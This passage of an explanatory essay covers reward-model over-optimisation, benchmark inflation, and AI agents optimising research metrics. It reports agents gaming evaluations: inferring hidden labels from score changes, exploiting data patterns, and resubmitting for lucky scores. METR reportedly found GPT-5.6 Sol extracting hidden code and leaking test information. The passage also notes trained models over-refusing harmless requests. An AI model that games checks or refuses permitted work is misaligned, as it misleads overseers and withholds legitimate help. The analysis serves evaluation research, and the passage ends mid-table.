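The shape of the curve is a clue to why the proxy fails. Regressional failure with normally distributed noise can make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but can't make it fall. The researchers therefore attributed the fall mostly to extremal failure, where optimisation produces answers unlike any that the proxy was trained on. Noise with occasional huge errors, as in the earlier software bug example, could also make the gold reward fall.

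Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Replacing the proxy periodically should help too. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh judgements before each, the reinforcement-learning formula implies a final gold reward that is higher by β × d × ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test. Fresh judgements would reduce only the losses that β describes, not those from ordinary noise.

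The gold reward was itself a model's output. Any gap between that model's scores and what people want is missing from the curves, so over-optimisation in practice could be worse than they show.

### Later work on over-optimisation

Some newer training methods adjust the chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalising long answers, a common remedy, didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

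The 2022 experiments left open how far a developer can safely push a proxy built from a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this with a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and keeps the KL below K, the expected gain is at most

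σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. One limit comes from staying close to the starting model and the other from how little M comparisons can reveal about which answers are best. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation brings no more true reward.

In this theory the gold reward levels off instead of falling. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate that the data allow, so its expected score equals the expected gold reward, and further optimisation can't lower that reward. A fall like the one Gao and his colleagues measured can therefore happen only if the proxy is systematically wrong about some of the answers that optimisation finds.

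To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward rose in line with √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, the results couldn't distinguish this formula from ln M, but √(ln M) fit better for the two larger proxies, at least when the comparisons contained no noise.

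Gold scores are rare outside such experiments. Kaggle's private scores and GSM1k's matched questions come close, but they only show whether a gain holds on more questions of the same kind.

### Scores at equal compute

Around the end of 2023, developers began to mention in their technical reports that they had included question-and-answer data in pre-training or chosen training text by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, set out to measure how much these practices had raised scores. They don't regard training on the test task as cheating, since it needs no leaked questions and may make models more useful.

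They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the formula

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

to their scores. A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is training compute and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average gap between new and old at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

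Algorithmic progress would also shift the curve upward, so a shift like this doesn't by itself show that the benchmark has diverged from what it measures. Suppose newer models lead by 7 points at equal compute. Their developers may have found a more efficient way to train, or may have given the models more practice at multiple-choice questions. Adding a second test in a different format, or giving every model the same practice before the test, can help separate these causes.

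| Cause of the lead | Lead on the benchmark | Lead on a second test in another format | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | 7 | about 7 | about 7 |
| More practice at the format | 7 | about 0 | about 0 |

To give every model equal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them all on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The gaps between newer and older models became small and statistically insignificant. Older models improved a great deal, some of them from chance-level scores, while newer ones improved little, as expected if they had already trained on similar material.

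The researchers then created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers gave the copies and originals an equal amount of additional practice, the lead disappeared. This shows that the adjustment can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

To test the change of format, they used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual way to score these is to show the model a question without the options and see which answer it rates as most probable. Newer models had no significant lead when scored that way. When the researchers listed the options for the same questions, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Hiding the options on MMLU removed the lead there. Newer models had apparently become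 better at picking from a list without learning many more facts per unit of compute. Memorised MMLU answers would not explain why the lead on ARC depends on the format.

The adjustment also changed the order of the models. On GSM8K, they moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. These shifts are much larger than those Recht and colleagues saw when they retested image classifiers, and they support Hardt's concern that unequal preparation makes rankings of language models unreliable.

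The adjustment also made progress look smaller. The researchers drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the older models alone and once for all 56 models. The area between the lines measures how much the newer models improved on the best earlier results, and it was a sixth as large after the adjustment.

Some of that five sixths of the progress may still have been real. Many of the newer models were small for the amount of text they had trained on, which usually lowers accuracy at a given level of compute. If they matched the older models anyway, their training may have improved in ways that the comparison doesn't show. The newer models are also cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after similar training compute, with about a ninth of the parameters.

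The 19 points on GSM8K mean a better model for someone who wants it for school arithmetic and won't fine-tune it, but they would mislead someone who takes the score as a sign of reasoning ability or algorithmic progress.

Giving models the same training before a test may also show more clearly what they have in common. Zhang et al., in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that this restores the link between a model's perplexity and its task scores, which ordinary testing obscures. With this training, a single factor accounted for nearly all the differences between models' scores. That makes the adjusted rankings more credible, but they describe what a model could do after further training, and most users get the model without it.

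### Fitting old models and testing new ones

The comparison of old and new models used one dividing date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, repeated the exercise over several periods with thousands of models, most of which had been through post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a specialist. For each benchmark they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below. It has the form

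boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the logarithm of compute, and y₀, L, a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, then flattens near the highest score that models seem able to reach. The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period lay above it. They would expect about 2% to do so if nothing had changed between the periods.

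On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the share of new models above the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. That tolerance is generous, because it allows 4%, twice the expected share. The later periods were also only three months long, so a drift too slow to fail any one test could still add up over two years. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the boundary clearly moved up.

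The rise in mathematics scores, like the lead on GSM8K, could come from better training or from more practice. In the paper, base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, which suggests that post-training matters much more in mathematics. Post-training can both teach a model to reason and accustom it to the style of a test.

The researchers also checked mathematics scores for contamination and found no clear evidence that it had inflated frontier models' results on AIME 2025, a US school contest. Comparing benchmarks in this way is more informative than looking at a shift on just one. Suppose newer models gain 20 points on a contest whose answers were online before their training and 12 points on an equally hard contest held afterwards. General progress in mathematics should raise both scores, so the extra 8 points on the earlier contest might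 come from contamination.

Such a comparison would miss training on the test task, because practice at contest problems raises both scores equally. It is also imprecise, because the AIME has only 30 questions a year, which gives a score of 80% a margin of error of about 14 points. Averaging over many models only partly reduces this error, because they all answer the same 30 questions.

### One scale for many benchmarks

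Benchmarks saturate so quickly that few of them cover more than a year or two of progress at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then turns many failures into successes. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

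Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula in effect estimates the rest. To set the scale, they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

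Gaps between predicted and actual scores can point to models that do unusually well on one test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different skills. The gap can't show whether a model is better at programming or only better suited to SWE-bench.

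As an outside check, the researchers compared the capability index with METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for a typical single benchmark. This agreement supports using the index to rank models, but it would not reveal a divergence in rate. If the index rose 50% too fast throughout, the line relating it to the logarithm of the time horizon would be flatter, but R² would stay the same.

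### Could the index reveal over-optimised benchmarks?

An index of many benchmarks still overstates progress if developers have optimised for most of them. One way to check is to separate the benchmarks that developers advertise when they launch a model from those they rarely mention, put both groups on a common scale, and compare how fast scores rise in each.

The paper's confidence interval gives an idea of how sensitive this test could be. It implies a standard error of about 0.056 units a year when all the data contribute to the estimate. If each group held half the data, its own standard error would be about 0.08, and the standard error of the difference about 0.11. The estimated difference would then have to exceed 0.22 units a year, or 40% of the overall rate, to be statistically significant. The true difference would have to be about 0.31 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting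 it. The test would therefore probably not detect a difference if advertised benchmarks rose a third faster than the others.

Two other problems make a difference harder to see. First, practice for an advertised benchmark can raise scores on an unadvertised one with the same kind of question. Second, the formula can absorb inflation into the slope. If stronger models get more specialised preparation for a benchmark, in proportion to their capability, their scores on it will rise faster than they should. The fit will then give the benchmark a steeper slope, as if it separated models sharply, and leave no suspicious gap between predicted and actual scores. This could partly explain the sharper separation that Lewis found in newer benchmarks, though better-designed benchmarks would produce it too.

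Researchers would therefore learn more from a test like this if they found a large difference than if they found none. They would still need to investigate a large difference further, because developers may choose to advertise the benchmarks on which real progress is fastest.

### Noise, jumps and ceilings

All of these methods assume that scores change fairly smoothly as compute or capability grows, which is often untrue. Zhang, Jin and colleagues cite research by Lourie and colleagues (2025), among others, on how noisily benchmark scores scale and how loosely they follow pre-training loss. In their own data, base models with more compute often did worse than ones with less. A fitted curve can therefore be wrong by several points even without gaming, so a shift across many model families is more trustworthy than one in a few models.

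Some scores jump because of how the test counts success. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability 0.5, the model scores 0.1%. At 0.8 it scores 11%, and at 0.95 it scores 60%. The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most claims of abilities emerging suddenly in large models come from metrics like this.

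The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that accuracy on MMLU stays at about 25%, the level of guessing, until pre-training loss falls below about 2.2. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer. But when they trained older models on 64,000 practice questions, the models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations instead of about 10²². The relation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute also became much closer to a straight line, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

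A model that scores no better than guessing may still have the underlying knowledge, and a sudden rise in scores doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has gamed the test. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes models that still score at chance and uses the results to try to predict when larger models will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Ceilings can also make steady progress look like a change in the kind of progress. On many benchmarks, scores on easy tasks have recently stopped improving while scores on hard tasks have begun to improve quickly. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that steady growth in one ability produces much the same pattern. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. The table shows the model's predictions for three invented tasks as ability rises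 in equal steps.

| Rise in ability | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 98% | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 95% | 51% |

In the first step, the score on the medium task rises most, by 23 points. In the third step, the score on the hard task rises by 23 points and the score on the medium task by only 7. Someone comparing an easy benchmark with a hard one would see progress slow on the first and accelerate on the second, and might wrongly conclude that the two benchmarks had stopped measuring the same thing.

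Meng and colleagues fitted this model to METR's data. For AI models released from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, it correctly predicted that performance would improve fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The predicted gain on these tasks was 39 percentage points a year, and the actual gain was 37. The predictions were less accurate for tasks of one to four minutes, where performance improved by 17 points a year instead of the predicted 31, and for tasks over four hours, where it improved by 21 instead of 13.

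The faster gain on the longest tasks might come from a real change in the models, or it might come from their harnesses, because developers and evaluators usually run new models in new harnesses. On METR's longest tasks, only one of the newer models had run in a harness that older models had also used. The researchers therefore used LiveCodeBench, where models write programs without a harness. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether newer models did better on hard problems than that estimate predicted.

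They did, by about 0.40 in log-odds, which would raise a success rate of 18% to 25%. The result holds for new problems and new contests, and resampling the problems gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67. It is much less certain for other developers' models. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and resampling whole model families gives an interval that includes zero. All the evidence comes from competitive programming. If the effect is real, an index with one number per model would either count it as general ability or miss it, depending on how many hard problems its benchmarks contain.

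## What happens when AI agents optimise a research metric?

AI agents can test far more ideas than a human team, so they put more optimisation pressure on whatever metric guides them. In an Anthropic study published in April 2026, nine agents spent a total of 800 hours on one research problem, at about $22 per agent-hour. In a second study, in August, agents proposed about 1,600 training methods for ten problems, while 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas.

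Even if every attempt is honest, luck inflates the best score more as the number of attempts grows. If the methods are equally good and their scores have normally distributed noise, the best of four will score about 1.0 standard deviation too high on average, and the best of 150 about 2.6.

In both studies, agents also posted their scores and code to a shared forum, so one agent's score could guide all the others. In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum on one problem. The best result fell from 23% to 17% of the possible improvement, though they ran each version only once. Sharing probably speeds up the search, but it also lets every agent's scores influence the final choice, and the possible error on a reused test grows with the number of scores that influence that choice.

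### One metric in four settings

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study, asked how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

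Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the weak teacher, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Each point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 in this example, and the same measurement error would change it more if the gap between teacher and ceiling were narrower.

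The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher model and a 4-billion-parameter student. The teacher and student had to judge which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Both figures come from held-out questions, some from different sources than the training data. But the agents could submit predictions and see their PGR as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues concede that the test set was "essentially" a validation set. The 0.97 is the score the agents were trying to raise, so evidence that the method works more widely has to come from data they had not used.

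The researchers therefore applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer code, retuning only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

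The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's own training software and data on which chat answers are more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This figure isn't a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with the others. It may also come from a different method. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, not 0.97.

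Wen and colleagues think the method failed because it needs the strong model to have useful preferences before training. The method compares those preferences with the teacher's labels to identify wrong labels. On Anthropic's data, the preferences were too weak for this. The researchers had prompted the model to choose A or B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have helped.

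The second method seems to have failed on code for a similar reason. It also relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate on code than on maths. So model size may not have been the main obstacle in either case. Both methods depended on conditions that held for the chat data and the small models, and the agents had no reason to check whether those conditions would hold elsewhere. But one trial of one method on Sonnet 4 can't show how often such methods would fail on large models.

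### Limits on submissions

Some of the agents' high scores had little to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Agents found patterns in the data that revealed answers, kept the luckiest of many training runs, and inferred some hidden labels from changes in their scores. The researchers had removed obvious patterns beforehand and had not predicted any of these tactics. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries in which agents gamed the test.

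An obvious remedy is to limit submissions, as Kaggle does. Wen and colleagues found that this suppressed the behaviour only when agents were limited to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under higher, more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and behaved the same way. Blum and Hardt's Ladder would make it harder to infer hidden labels, because changing a few answers would usually move the score by less than the Ladder's margin. But it wouldn't prevent an agent from using patterns in the data, which can raise the score by a lot.

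On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on out-of-distribution test questions from a different source, presumably because the same patterns occurred there. The researchers therefore had the agents search on the chat data and kept maths and code for checking transfer. The 0.94 on maths is more credible because the agents had not developed the transferred methods around the patterns in maths and code.

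Wen and colleagues advise others to give agents several datasets during the search and then test the results on entirely new ones.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues followed much of this advice. They chose ten unwanted behaviours, which they call alignment failures, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

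The agents were trying to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The researchers then combined these shares by geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 100% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 67% but the geometric mean is only 22%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

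The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants). The researchers acknowledge that choosing the best of about 150 methods biases these figures upwards. The bias is probably modest. Suppose that 150 methods each truly close 40% of the gap on four benchmarks of 200 questions, starting from a baseline of 50%. The luckiest would appear to close about 48%, or somewhat less, because all the methods answer the same questions and chance tends to affect their scores in the same way. An error of that size would matter for sycophancy but not for most of the other failures.

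Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which the agents never saw, that tested the same underlying behaviour in a different setting. For deception, the agents worked on benchmarks in which a model lies under pressure, and the hidden benchmark gave the model new reasons to lie. For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard scored better than the original model on the hidden benchmark.

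The final test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour in another. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it served as a validation set, but they did not use Petri to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every Petri test, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

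A higher score didn't always mean a safer model, though. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. Almost all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle. The agents' later gains were therefore mostly limited to the benchmarks, much as the true reward levelled off in Aouad and colleagues' theory.

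The comparison with people is better evidence about the effect of feedback than about talent. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea, but they never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but the 85% is an average of the winners from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

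### Why did these methods transfer better?

The evidence is strongest for using several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, but scored the agents on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

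The researchers then tried the same thing with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents, with one benchmark per team, proposed 1,188 methods in total. A typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's best method on three other benchmarks, the average score barely differed from the original model's.

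Part of the problem was that a model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a check for this closed 29%. The check was necessary because the benchmark didn't include harmless requests, the kind of neglect that Campbell's law predicts.

The hidden benchmark probably explains less. The leaderboard's top methods already beat the original model on this benchmark in all ten cases, before the researchers used it to choose a method. It may have helped them choose among several good methods.

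Submissions also changed between April and August, from predictions for each test question to a trained model. In August the agents never saw the questions, so they couldn't work on individual answers. A second AI system also read each method's code and could reject it before training. A later search of 1,601 records of the agents' work still found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard. The search relied partly on agents describing their intentions in their written reasoning, so it could have missed cheating by agents that didn't.

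Sonnet 4 may also have had less room for easy gains than the models in the other study. Chen and colleagues started from released models already trained to follow instructions, but for each failure they picked the suitable model with the most room to improve.

The August study also didn't test the same increase in model size. Its largest models in these transfer tests had 14 billion parameters. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Sonnet 4, but the increase from a 4-billion-parameter model to Sonnet 4 was almost certainly much more than 4.7-fold. The better transfer in August could therefore come from the study's design, easier tasks or the smaller increase in size. Only the effect of using several benchmarks has been tested directly.

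Chen and colleagues used agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to try more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of one commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agents searched directly on the large model, so the work didn't test whether methods found on small models carry over. The agents also used Petri scores to guide the search, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent final test.

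### Search, selection and final test

These studies used scores to guide the agents' search, to choose which result to keep, and to test that result afterwards. These uses correspond to the usual training, validation and test splits, applied to whole research methods.

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, optimises a research agent itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe its two loops in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, an agent writes and revises code for tasks such as training a model, guided by public scores. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's harness and keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets a higher average score on private data that the inner agent never sees. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a new version can't score higher just by using a larger budget.

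| Study | Guides the search | Selects the result | Tests it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | PGR on chat data | PGR on chat data | Maths and code; one method on Sonnet 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three to five benchmarks | One hidden benchmark | Petri |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Public task scores | Private task scores | Four outside benchmarks |

In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The private data could be used to detect an inner agent that had merely adapted to the public scores. But the outer agent read the private scores of earlier versions before proposing each new one, so those scores served as feedback for the outer loop.

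One accepted change also shows why the rise in the private score needs outside confirmation. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the private scoring program and wiped out the results for all the others. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation rather than exploiting it, but a repair like this could still raise the private score without making the agent any better at research.

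The four outside benchmarks covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting, and were not used in the search or the selection. The final agent, from step 85, matched or beat the human-built one on all four, which is good evidence that at least some of the improvement was real.

The order of the improved agents varied more between benchmarks. The version from step 85 had a higher private score than the one from step 47 and did better on the programming contests and the research code, but it did worse on the machine-learning competitions and slightly worse on the weather task, where the two were nearly identical. These differences in order could come from noise, since the researchers ran three of the four benchmarks only three times per task, or from rewrites that suited some tasks at the expense of others.

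Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had become more inclined to exploit a measure. Agents wrote faster versions of small programs, and the researchers tested how much of the speed-up remained in a full training run. They judged that the original agent had exploited the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. The drop from the original to the final agent is encouraging, but the difference between the final and human-built agents is only about three cases.

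The final agent's harness contained a rule against choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. The researchers replayed the runs and found that the rule had never changed a choice, because it lowered the scores without changing their order. Halving the winner's score in the earlier example of 100 training changes had the same limitation.

All five researchers work at Weco AI, which supplied the baseline, a human-built agent it uses in its product. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the result. A weak baseline would have made the new system look more impressive. The researchers partly address this concern by noting that the human-built agent ranks among the strongest on FML-Bench, the outside benchmark of research code.

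The researchers also put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop, to see whether a better research agent is better at improving itself. After three runs each, the step-47 agent had reached an average private score of 0.780 and the human-built agent 0.782. The runs varied too much to say which was better, and the researchers considered a decisive test too expensive.

### Awarded and intended scores

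Separating the three kinds of score doesn't help if the final test gives credit for the wrong thing. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for this in 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They compared the score that a run received with the score it would have earned without the shortcut:

gap = awarded score − intended score

Measuring the intended score usually requires another run, with the shortcut removed or the scoring repaired. The researchers had a sound comparison in only five cases, where the gap between the reported and intended scores ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission.

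The smallest gap was on Frontier Science, where agents are supposed to work out answers to research questions. Many agents found the paper that a question came from and copied its answer. Answers that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, and the rest scored 0.403. Searching the web is normal for an agent and may be what a user wants. It makes the score misleading only because the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning.

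The share of records with unearned credit, or with another flaw that affected the score, ranged from 0% to 67%. These figures don't show how common the problem is in general, because the researchers picked out suspicious records in advance for five benchmarks and looked only at passing runs for Frontier Science, which had the highest rate. An AI judge decided which records were flawed. When the researchers checked 53 of its decisions by hand, 94% of the records it flagged were flawed, but it had missed about a quarter of the real cases. The researchers' internal test suites all had rates of 1% or less, but outsiders can't easily check those results.

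The second-highest rate is more relevant to AI research. Shao and colleagues found problems in 24 of 36 records from AutoLab, a set of tasks in which agents improve models and computer systems. In one record, the agent received full marks for submitting a published solution already known to be the best possible, with no sign that it had searched for a solution itself.

### Research without a score

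*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven leading models on 36 AutoLab tasks, with three attempts at each task. Its scores could include some of the same unearned credit, though Shao and colleagues' rate may not apply because the models were different. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 when the researchers averaged the attempts, but only 0.122 when they took each model's best. A developer who reports only the best of several attempts therefore hides much of the difference in reliability.

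Li and colleagues then checked whether the agents had produced anything new. AI judges reviewed each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. Only three qualified as new approaches. Most of the others adapted or combined known techniques, so the researchers describe current agents as closer to engineering optimisers than to independent researchers.

AI agents may not need "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, when a good metric exists. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of taste, and that evaluating results could become the hard part of alignment research. But much research has no metric for agents to optimise.

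Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each one, it had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional money for computing to write a conference paper, which researchers from the original study then reviewed.

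The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and presented the weak negative results as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that nothing could work.

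The agents applied little optimisation pressure, and both used less than half of their model budget. They received feedback from AI reviewers, and their own reviewing system never accepted a draft. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cases of agents hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper look better, although agents have fewer ways to exploit a score when they aren't given one to raise.

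Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the work, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, they saw most of the same failures, but that agent spent its whole budget in about two days. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

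The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human ones, so Kirgis and colleagues suggested that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. Such a reviewer would be another reward model, with the same risk of over-optimisation. It would also have to recognise good work. Both papers in the main experiments were poor, so the results can't show whether the AI reviewers were judging quality or would have rejected any paper.

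## Do better scores and more code mean faster AI research?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects, but reviewers rejected both papers. Passing tests is only the first step towards faster research, and a gain can shrink at every step. People also have to accept the work, the accepted work has to be useful, and it has to save time on tasks that were holding research up.

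### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon converts test results into hours of skilled human work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, records how often it succeeds, and calculates the length of task on which it would succeed half the time. To find that length, METR fits an S-shaped curve, which in a simple form is

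chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and s is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for a working day, because it fails half the tasks of that length.

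Results on a few long tasks can change the horizon a lot. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 12 hours. If the success rate on 16-hour tasks were 70% instead, the horizon would be about 420 hours. With only five tasks of that length, a different result on one of them changes the success rate by 20 points.

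METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

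| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
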